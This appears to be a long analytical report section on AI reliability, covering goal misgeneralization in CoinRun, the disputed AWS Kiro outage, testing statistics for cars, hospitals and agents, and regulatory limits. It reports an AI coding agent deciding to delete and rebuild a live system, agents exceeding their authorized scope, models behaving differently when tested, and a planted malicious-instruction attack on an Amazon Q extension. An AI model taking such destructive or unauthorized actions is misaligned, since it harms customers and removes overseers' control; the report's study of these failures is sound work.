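An agent takes a series of actions, so a wrong cue can send it towards the wrong destination. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some results of its actions. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin.

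The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, and nobody had told the agent to move right. But getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. The 100,000 layouts taught the agent to handle new obstacles but could not teach it which of the two aims was intended, because no level separated them.

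When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered across only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had fixed it themselves. In a hospital or a power station, designers would have to guess which features always occur together in their data. A little variety was also not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that corrects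 the failure without rewarding the agent in the changed levels, but the agent still practised in them. The method therefore requires examples of the new conditions before those conditions can do harm.

The phrase "wrong goal" simplifies what the agent learned. When the researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could pass through, the agent kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. One part of the network had learned to move the agent right, another had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to assign high value to the coin. Here, a "goal" is a description of behaviour that predicts what the agent will do next, and does not imply that the agent wants anything.

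In another experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

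### Losing competence and keeping it

A system in unfamiliar conditions can lose its skills, like an agent that freezes or wanders at random. Or it can keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell these failures apart. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the agent is only following fixed responses. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and, on average,

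$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a simulated agent was pursuing a goal when the agent walked efficiently to where its goal used to be, and about 7% when the agent mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems, so nobody can simply run it on a commercial coding agent.

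Langosco and colleagues think a system that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that loses its skills, because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad results. For example, software might be meant to send patients home once they have recovered. In its training records, patients who left early had usually recovered, so it learns to arrange early departures. If it loses its skills at a new hospital, it books the wrong ambulances and leaves forms blank, and the staff soon switch it off. Software that keeps its skills completes every form but sends patients home while they are still sick. This second failure harms more patients and is harder to notice because the paperwork is in order.

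Goal misgeneralization differs from giving the software the wrong instruction. If the hospital had rewarded early departures directly, the software would be doing what its owners asked and would score well by their measure. With goal misgeneralization, the instruction is right but the software scores badly on it, so an owner can find the problem by measuring the intended result in the new setting.

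An incompetent system is not always less harmful than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In a video game, the worst an incompetent agent can do is lose. But the Cruise car dragged a woman because its software did not recognise that she was underneath, which is a failure of competence. The harm from either kind of failure depends on what the system controls.

It is harder to say whether a language model has learned the wrong cue or the wrong goal. An X-ray classifier labels one image at a time, so it makes little sense to ask what goal it is pursuing. An agent built on a language model can plan and act over many steps, like the agent in CoinRun, but its designers cannot list everything that occurred together in its training data. The test itself may be a cue, which might explain why the models Breeden mentioned behave differently in tests. Agents also often fail to repeat a task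 they have already solved, so a single bad action does not show that an agent has learned a stable wrong goal.

### The disputed Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a service interruption in December 2025 that involved its AI coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report that made the incident public in February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a live system. The agent reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

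Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless someone changes its settings. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

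The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. If both accounts are right, the outage required both a bad choice by the agent and permissions that let it carry out that choice. Amazon is correct that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage. But an ordinary tool deletes a live system only when someone tells it to, whereas the agent reportedly decided on the deletion without being told.

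Misgeneralization could explain that choice. Programmers often delete and rebuild test environments, because nobody depends on them and starting again is quicker than repairing them. An agent that had learned this habit from such cases might wrongly apply it to a live service that people depend on. This is only a guess. Testing it would mean giving the agent the same task many times, varying whether the system was live, and seeing whether its choice changed, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. The agent may equally have lacked the information that customers were using the system, in which case the fault lay in what it was told.

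Excessive permissions are a better-supported and more useful explanation. With narrower access, the agent could not have deleted the system, whatever it had learned. AWS later required a colleague's review for access to live systems and trained its staff. A second reviewer is a sensible defence against careless people as well as faulty agents, so it seems unfair of The Decoder to find these measures hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. Knight Capital had a similar gap in its safeguards because it lacked a cutoff.

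Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The Financial Times described only two outages, the other involving a different Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Two outages are too few to settle the question. Even if Amazon published how many changes its agents make, the outage rate per change would be very uncertain, because a count of two is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 outages over the same period.

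The argument resumed in March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping site, one of which lasted nearly six hours. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* cites a Financial Times report that new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, had contributed to the incidents. Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. It said an engineering team had made an error, which Amazon's systems let spread further than it should have. A senior executive still told staff that the company would temporarily add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

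Other incidents with coding agents had different causes. TechTarget reports that in 2025 someone planted malicious instructions in an Amazon Q extension after AWS had given an access token the wrong permissions. That was an attack, so it isn't evidence of what the model had learned. TechTarget also mentions that an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, "went awry" for an early customer in July 2025. By 2026, agents had also exceeded their authorized scope elsewhere, including in the security evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite.

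Human review may be weaker than these companies' policies suggest. In a survey of 1,100 developers, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their projects. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for scanning code and so benefits from such worries. Still, an approval rule will do little if reviewers are too busy to read the changes.

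### Do the products work at all?

Raji and colleagues would ask whether a product works before asking about an agent's aims. They argue that policymakers, companies and critics share a "functionality assumption", debating how to use AI responsibly while taking for granted that it does what its sellers claim. They cite a review that found few AI ethics guidelines acknowledge that a system might not work as advertised. A right to an explanation has a similar weakness, because telling a rejected applicant how to improve their chances is useful only if the model's decisions reflect something real.

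Critics of technology can spread the same assumption. Raji and colleagues borrow the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on inflated claims about what a technology can do. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for supposedly manipulating voters with personality profiles. Its product was barely better than chance at assigning people the right profile.

The assumption that a product works matters because it changes which questions a regulator asks. Regulators need to weigh a product's benefits against its harms only if it works, since a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. New York's transit authority reportedly continued with facial recognition after a pilot with a 100% error rate, which was a mistake however one balances security against privacy. It is also easier to determine whether a product works than whether it is ethical, since a regulator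 can often measure performance. Raji and colleagues point to US rules for medical software as an exception to the assumption, because those rules require evidence of performance.

They chose their 283 cases from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and kept a case only if a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. The cases are good evidence that AI can fail in many different ways, but they can't show how often deployed AI fails, because the database doesn't include systems that work.

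Alignment researchers reply that a wrong aim becomes more dangerous as a system gets better at pursuing it. On this view, making products work without checking what they have learned to pursue could turn a harmless failure into a serious one.

The two sides also disagree about what alignment is. Raji and colleagues describe it as a worry for an industry that can already get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective and only has to choose the right one. CoinRun does not fit that description, because the researchers stated the right objective and the agent pursued another. Goal misgeneralization therefore belongs on Raji and colleagues' list of failures, and a regulator who required proof that a system achieves its intended purpose in new conditions would address both sides' concerns.

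A simple model shows when each side is right. Let $c$ be the chance that a system accomplishes what it attempts, and $q$ the chance that it attempts the wrong thing. Achieving the right thing brings a benefit $B$, achieving the wrong thing causes a loss $L$, and failing at either costs $F$. The expected value of using the system is

$$V = c\,[(1-q)B - qL] - (1-c)F$$

Greater competence raises $V$ only if

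$$q < \frac{B+F}{B+L}$$

Suppose $B$ and $F$ are both 1. A coding assistant that can only suggest changes might waste a few hours if it achieves the wrong thing, so let $L$ be 3. Greater competence then helps unless the assistant has the wrong aim more than half the time, so Raji and colleagues are right that the priority is to make it work. For an agent that can delete live systems, $L$ might be 99. Greater competence then does harm if the agent has the wrong aim in more than 2% of cases, so the alignment researchers are right to worry.

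The model holds $q$ fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Training on more varied levels gave the CoinRun agents better aims, and similar training might improve both competence and aims in other systems. But a company can quickly raise $L$ by giving an agent more access, without changing the agent itself.

Researchers seldom debate this directly with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed only 32 of the 3,555 papers they examined as direct attempts to discredit the other field, and those came disproportionately from AI ethics. They also criticize the habit of dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny that AI is capable. Raji and colleagues can demand proof that a product works without denying that AI is capable. Their demand applies more strongly to an agent that can act on a live system than to one that can only make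 suggestions.

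## Testing methods that serve all these fields

Hospitals, welfare offices, carmakers and banks can use the same methods to test whether a system works, though each leaves some questions open. A system that passes $n$ independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about $3/n$, so testing alone usually can't show that disasters are rare enough. Tests also need enough people from every group the system will affect, conditions that resemble real use, and, for AI agents, several runs of the same task.

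### What a clean record proves

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability $p$ of failure and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Then take logarithms of both sides. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

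$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. By the same rule, an agent that passes all 165 tasks of a benchmark could still have a failure rate of nearly 2%. The shutdown software at Sizewell B, which is allowed one failure in 10,000 demands, would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to make the same claim.

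In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Tests of more common events need fewer miles:

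| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to show this for deaths. Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as fixed, although it fell by more than a third between 1994, when it was 1.73, and 2013.

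The table explains why Waymo's 271.3 million miles can show a clear advantage in injuries but not in deaths. Smaller samples show even less. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance could only show that the death rate there was below about 56 per 100 million miles, roughly 50 times the national rate for human drivers. In Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence about country roads.

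### When trials differ or depend on one another

The $3/n$ rule holds only if real use resembles the test. Suppose a car drives 3 million miles in dry weather without a failure, which puts its dry-weather failure rate below about one per million miles. If 2% of its later driving is in snow, where it fails once every 10,000 miles, snow alone adds two failures per million miles driven, which more dry testing would not have revealed.

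*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that software updates cause a similar problem, because the evidence applies only to the old version. When a developer redesigns a car that has caused a death, the change that fixes the fault may also make the earlier data obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

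Trials can also depend on one another. If a company completes 3,000 independent test drives without a failure, it can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. But if it made 100 drives on each of 30 routes, and the car either always fails on a route or never does, it has only 30 independent trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. For the same reason, the hundreds of Waymo cars that met dark traffic lights on one evening provided evidence about only one blackout.

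In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons why failures cluster. A system may receive a series of similar inputs that it cannot handle, as when an aircraft keeps flying through turbulence. A failure may also corrupt the software's internal state and make another failure more likely. Salako and Zhao therefore model the probability that one failure follows another separately from the overall failure rate.

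Salako and Zhao found that, surprisingly, a perfect record gives less confidence in certain scenarios than a record with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a perfect record can mean either that the system is reliable or that the dangerous conditions have not arrived yet, while a few isolated failures suggest that failures do not come in long runs. They also found scenarios in which assuming independence does no harm. An assessor therefore needs to check how much the assumption matters before relying on a result or rejecting it.

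### What engineers knew before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles. Zhao and colleagues also count what engineers have good reason to believe before road testing begins. Let $\theta$ be their confidence that the car meets a target failure rate $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that they need to rule out. The researchers then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief. If the car meets the target, it only just does so, and if it doesn't, its failure rate is only just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The failure-free miles needed to reach a final confidence $c$ are approximately

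$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Suppose $p$ is the human death rate and the target is a hundredth of it. Engineers who start out 90% confident that the car meets the target need 69 million miles to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while those who start out 10% confident need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two.

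The shorter test is only as good as the reasons for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system could provide these reasons, one that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify with conventional methods. But the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a fallback manoeuvre, so a backup needs strong evidence of its own. A researcher who had worked on the same problem wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that safe operation adds confidence only in proportion to what people could justify beforehand.

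### How many people a subgroup test needs

A test of several thousand people can still contain too few from a particular group to measure the group's error rate. Suppose the rate is 5% and a hospital wants to know it to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. With $d$ as the margin of error, the number of people it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

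The sample needs 1,825 patients from each group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample would need about 91,000 patients to include that many from the group.

The share of sick patients that a model misses is even harder to measure, because only sick patients can be used in the estimate. At the Michigan study's sepsis rate, a hospital would need nearly 28,000 admissions from one group to collect 1,825 cases. MetroHealth's 30 Asian patients with sepsis are far too few. If a model catches 60% of cases, an estimate from 30 patients has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Checking combinations of characteristics requires even more people. A city that wanted to check its welfare model for migrant women in each of ten districts would need 1,825 of them in every district.

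Cost is therefore one reason why small groups go untested. Another is that many organisations do not record which group a person belongs to. Results for small groups may also go unpublished. Waymo's charts, for example, show only the cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison. This avoids misleading readers with noisy numbers, but it also leaves out the places with the least evidence.

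Detecting only large differences takes far fewer people. If a model is wrong for 10% of patients in the majority group and 30% in a minority group, testing about 60 people from each gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A hospital that cannot find 1,825 members of a group can still check for a gap this large. It can also recruit more people from small groups or pool its records with other hospitals', though pooling can hide a failure that occurs at only one hospital.

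### Testing for changed conditions

Four methods show how a system copes with conditions unlike those in which its builders developed it:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test at a new site | Whether accuracy holds up in another place | Misleading cues that every site shares |
| Stress test | How the system behaves in difficult conditions that testers choose | Conditions that nobody thought of |
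| Silent trial | How accurate the system is on live data, and how many alerts it raises | Whether staff would respond, and whether that would help anyone |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether performance is getting worse | Rare faults, and any harm done before the numbers change |

Stress tests save time when dangerous conditions are rare. If 2% of drives take place in snow, a company would need 15,000 ordinary drives to get 300 in snow, but it can arrange those 300 directly. If the car passes them all, its failure rate in snow is below about 1%, and snow adds less than 0.02 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The calculation works only if the testers think of snow and know how common it is. Cruise's staff had dismissed a situation as too far-fetched, and their car later encountered it.

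In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and stores its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them. A hospital can later compare the stored scores with what happened to the patients. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss, such as blood results reaching the software hours after the time printed on them. Patients are safe from the model's mistakes, unlike the applicants in Amsterdam's live pilot, but they also don't benefit from its correct warnings.

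Silent trials work less well for systems that take a series of actions. Suppose an automated driving system runs silently while a person drives. If the system would have braked but the person does not, the data recorded afterwards don't show the situations the system would have faced. The same problem arises with an office agent after the first email it would have sent, because nobody receives that email or responds to it.

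### When staff act on the prediction

After launch, a useful warning can change the outcome that would have shown it to be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags 60 of them, along with 90 others, and staff treat everyone it flags. If the treatment saves half of the 60, the hospital's records contain 70 patients who deteriorated, only 30 of whom the model had flagged:

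| | True performance | Performance in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 60% | 43% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 40% | 20% |

More effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model could also learn that the patients it used to flag are fairly safe.

The distortion can also go the other way. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the hospital counts those orders as a sign of sepsis, the alert helps produce the diagnosis that makes it look correct. A silent trial before launch avoids both distortions. After launch, a hospital could hide the alerts for a random share of patients, but it would be withholding warnings that might save them.

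Engineers of automated vehicles face the same difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. To judge the decision, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their assumptions about other drivers.

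The same study shows why logs need to record the type of each failure. In its example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, a reader can't distinguish this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

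### Noticing that a system has got worse

Monitoring has to separate a real decline, often called drift, from ordinary bad luck. Suppose a hospital checks 400 predictions a month and normally finds that 5% are wrong. It expects 20 errors, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4$$

If it investigates only when the count is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, it waits for 34 errors. A clinic with 100 predictions a month expects five errors and would wait for 12, more than twice its usual number. Small sites therefore take longer to notice the same decline. They can use a more sensitive threshold, but they will get more false alarms.

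Monitoring is also slow when outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender may not know for years whether a loan was a mistake. In the meantime, staff can watch the model's inputs, such as the average age of applicants or the share of missing records. A sudden change in these inputs is an early warning, but inputs can also change without harm. They can also stay the same while their meaning changes, for instance when a new treatment makes a once-dangerous test result much less serious.

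A convenient measure of safety can improve for the wrong reason. Companies that test automated cars often count how many times the human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn that a fall in this number does not prove that the car is safer, because drivers may trust the software more as it improves, pay less attention, and fail to take over when they should.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

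Small error rates add up when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or 37%. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.95% of its steps.

Real agents may do better than this. One that noticed and repaired half its errors would finish 61% of the time. An agent whose errors all fell in a few tasks could complete up to 99% of its tasks. The same success rate per step can therefore produce very different completion rates, so a tester has to run whole tasks, several times each.

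The results of repeated runs also depend on how testers count success. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. One success may be enough for a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts, but an agent that handles customers' refunds needs to succeed every time.

Rabanser and colleagues grouped their twelve metrics under four headings, which they drew from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control:

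| Heading | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
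| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. To create the disturbances, the researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, renamed and reformatted data, and wrote five new versions of each instruction. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task.

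Most agents still worked well when tools broke or formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. This is a serious weakness in customer service, where people phrase the same request in different ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

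Newer models gave better confidence estimates, but these did not always show which tasks the models had failed. On the general-assistance benchmark, some of the most recent models were worse at this than earlier ones. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its estimates match its success rate perfectly, but a person reviewing its work can't use them to decide which results to check.

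The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and serious ones 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of tasks and one that commits serious violations in 2% both score 0.98, although a bank might tolerate the first and refuse to use the second. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests.

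The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for later ones. Another language model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the randomness that models normally use when choosing words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the tests.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

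A benchmark can make a good agent look unreliable if its answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. On these, agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better, because the faulty key had made correct, confident agents look overconfident. But 26 tasks is a very small test. By the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule, an agent that passed all of them could still fail about 11% of the time.

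A model can score well on a benchmark that doesn't measure the right thing. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, found that many benchmarks never clearly define what they are supposed to measure. A "medical reasoning" test, for example, might mostly measure recall of textbooks. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) add that benchmarks can measure what a model does but not how it affects the people who use it. A model could answer every question about sepsis correctly and still make the doctors who use it less careful.

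Tools for examining a model's internal activity can have the same weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined probes, small programs meant to use that activity to detect whether a language model treats a sentence as true. They found that a probe might instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation such as "not", much as the X-ray networks had recognised the hospital.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with different wording, data formats and faults. This would make it harder for an agent to look up the answers online and show whether its success depended on details that should not matter. It would not solve the problem of defining what to measure, because if the original task measures the wrong thing, the new versions will too.

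### A joint account of the evidence

Doubts about evaluations are common in both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field. About three-quarters of the papers from each field discussed what justifies believing a safety claim, the most common theme. The researchers therefore call a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish the largest opportunity for collaboration between the fields. A language model sorted the papers into themes, and nobody checked the results against an independent judgement, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

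They do not draft such an account, but the methods in this section suggest what it would need to contain. A developer would state which version it had tested, where, on how many people from each group, and whether anyone had acted on the results. From the same document, a safety researcher could see that an update had made the evidence out of date, and a fairness researcher could see that the test included only 30 people from a minority.

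Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also call for systematic studies of how safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. They cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups, and a mathematical result that making learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

The welfare and credit cases suggest other conflicts worth studying. Amsterdam left nationality data out of its model but needed that data to test the model for fairness. A lender might make its model more reliable by sending uncertain cases to staff. If the model is uncertain about 5% of applicants with thick credit files and 30% of those with thin ones, people with thin files are six times as likely to wait for a manual decision. A reliability engineer would see fewer errors and might not notice this disparity.

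Some researchers think evaluation research is worth funding, though mainly to address dangers other than unreliability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which technical research would reduce severe harm and make significant progress with $10 million over two years. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned tests for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks and deception. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part and only three or four rated the top area, so the ranking is weak evidence about what to fund first.

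### Which tests transfer between sectors

One objection to shared testing methods is that each sector needs its own tests. A test track is no use to a welfare office, and only clinicians can say when sepsis began. Sectors also demand different levels of proof. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, while 95% or 99% is common elsewhere. To claim that automated cars are as safe as human drivers, they would need to drive about 64 million miles without a death at 50% confidence, or 275 million at 95%.

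The objection holds for the content of a test, because each sector has to decide what counts as a failure, how many failures it can accept, which conditions to try and who judges the results. But the arithmetic is the same in every sector, because 300 independent cases without a failure support the same claim about the failure rate, whether the cases are scans, loans or braking. Test designs such as a silent trial or a separate check of each group also work across sectors.

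Some methods have already moved between sectors. The approach that Zhao and colleagues applied to cars came partly from work on nuclear protection systems, where assessors expect no failures during testing. Automated cars sometimes crash, so the researchers extended the mathematics to allow for a few failures.

Test results transfer between fields much less well than test methods do. Rabanser and colleagues applied the same metrics to both of their benchmarks and found that newer models were moderately more reliable at customer service but barely more reliable at general assistance. A hospital could use the same metrics, but it would have to rerun the tests on its own tasks.

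## Deciding where an unreliable system may not be used

Regulators can ban a use of AI, allow it only after testing, restrict the conditions in which it runs, or require its owner to switch it off when it performs badly. The EU's AI Act combines these limits, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. US federal agencies had to bring their riskiest systems up to a minimum standard by April 2026 or stop using them, and several missed the deadline. Strict limits can also cause harm, because people may die or lose money while they wait for a system that is better than the existing practice.

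### Four kinds of limit

A ban rules out a use no matter how well the system works. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and education. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A ban is simple to apply because nobody has to measure accuracy, but it is a crude response to unreliability because it also blocks later systems that work. A ban makes more sense for social scoring, which would be objectionable even if the software made no mistakes.

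Requiring evidence before permitting a system puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. The US rules for medical software that Raji and colleagues praised work this way. Because the evidence covers only what was tested, the permission should lapse when the system changes.

Allowing a system to be used only under stated conditions lets people benefit from it despite its known weaknesses. Automated cars, for example, have operating limits, and a hospital could restrict a sepsis model to the wards where it had tested the model. Somebody then has to notice when the conditions change.

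Automatic withdrawal takes a system out of use when its performance falls below a level its owner chose in advance. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from security agencies in the US, Australia and five other countries, recommends such thresholds for industrial equipment. Choosing the level early helps because people who have spent years on a project will usually want more time to fix it, as Amsterdam's team did before the city ended Smart Check. But a threshold does not protect against a sudden failure like Cruise's, which happened without a gradual decline beforehand.

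A hospital could use several of these limits at once. It might approve a sepsis model after a silent trial, restrict it to adult wards, and switch it off if, for three months in a row, fewer than 10% of its alerts were correct.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Abstention sets a limit case by case. The system decides the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to a person.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 applications and software that labels each of its answers as high, medium or low confidence. The software gives 700 high-confidence answers, of which 1% are wrong; 200 medium-confidence answers, of which 10% are wrong; and 100 low-confidence answers, of which 40% are wrong. Staff who worked without seeing the software's answers would get 2%, 10% and 15% of the same three groups wrong.

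| Cases passed to staff | Software's error rate on the rest | Software's errors | Staff errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| The 100 unsure cases | 3% | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| The unsure and fairly certain cases | 1% | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| All 1,000 | – | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Passing the 100 unsure cases to staff prevents 25 errors, and the software and staff together do better than either alone. Passing on another 200 makes the software look three times as accurate, but the total number of errors stays the same because staff are no better than the software at those cases. A supplier that advertises only the software's error rate can therefore lower that rate by handing more work to its customer.

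Abstention works only if the software is less certain when it is wrong, which was not always true of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Even in this example, the seven errors among the 700 certain cases never reach a person. Uncertain cases can also arrive all at once, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The table assumes that staff make up their own minds, but reviewers often see the software's answer first. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which a reviewer accepts that answer without checking it, $e_s$ the software's error rate on those cases and $e_r$ the reviewer's own. The error rate after review is

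$$e = a\,e_s + (1-a)\,e_r$$

If reviewers accept 80% of the answers in the unsure group, the group's error rate is $0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 35\%$, so review prevents five errors per 100 answers instead of 25.

Evidence on human review from real systems is mostly discouraging, though indirect. Michigan's investigators let through many fraud findings that the agency later reversed, Idaho's hearing officers deferred to the benefits formula, and many developers in SonarSource's survey did not always check AI-written code. These examples show that many reviewers lack the time, authority or knowledge to review carefully, but they don't show what share of errors a careful reviewer would catch.

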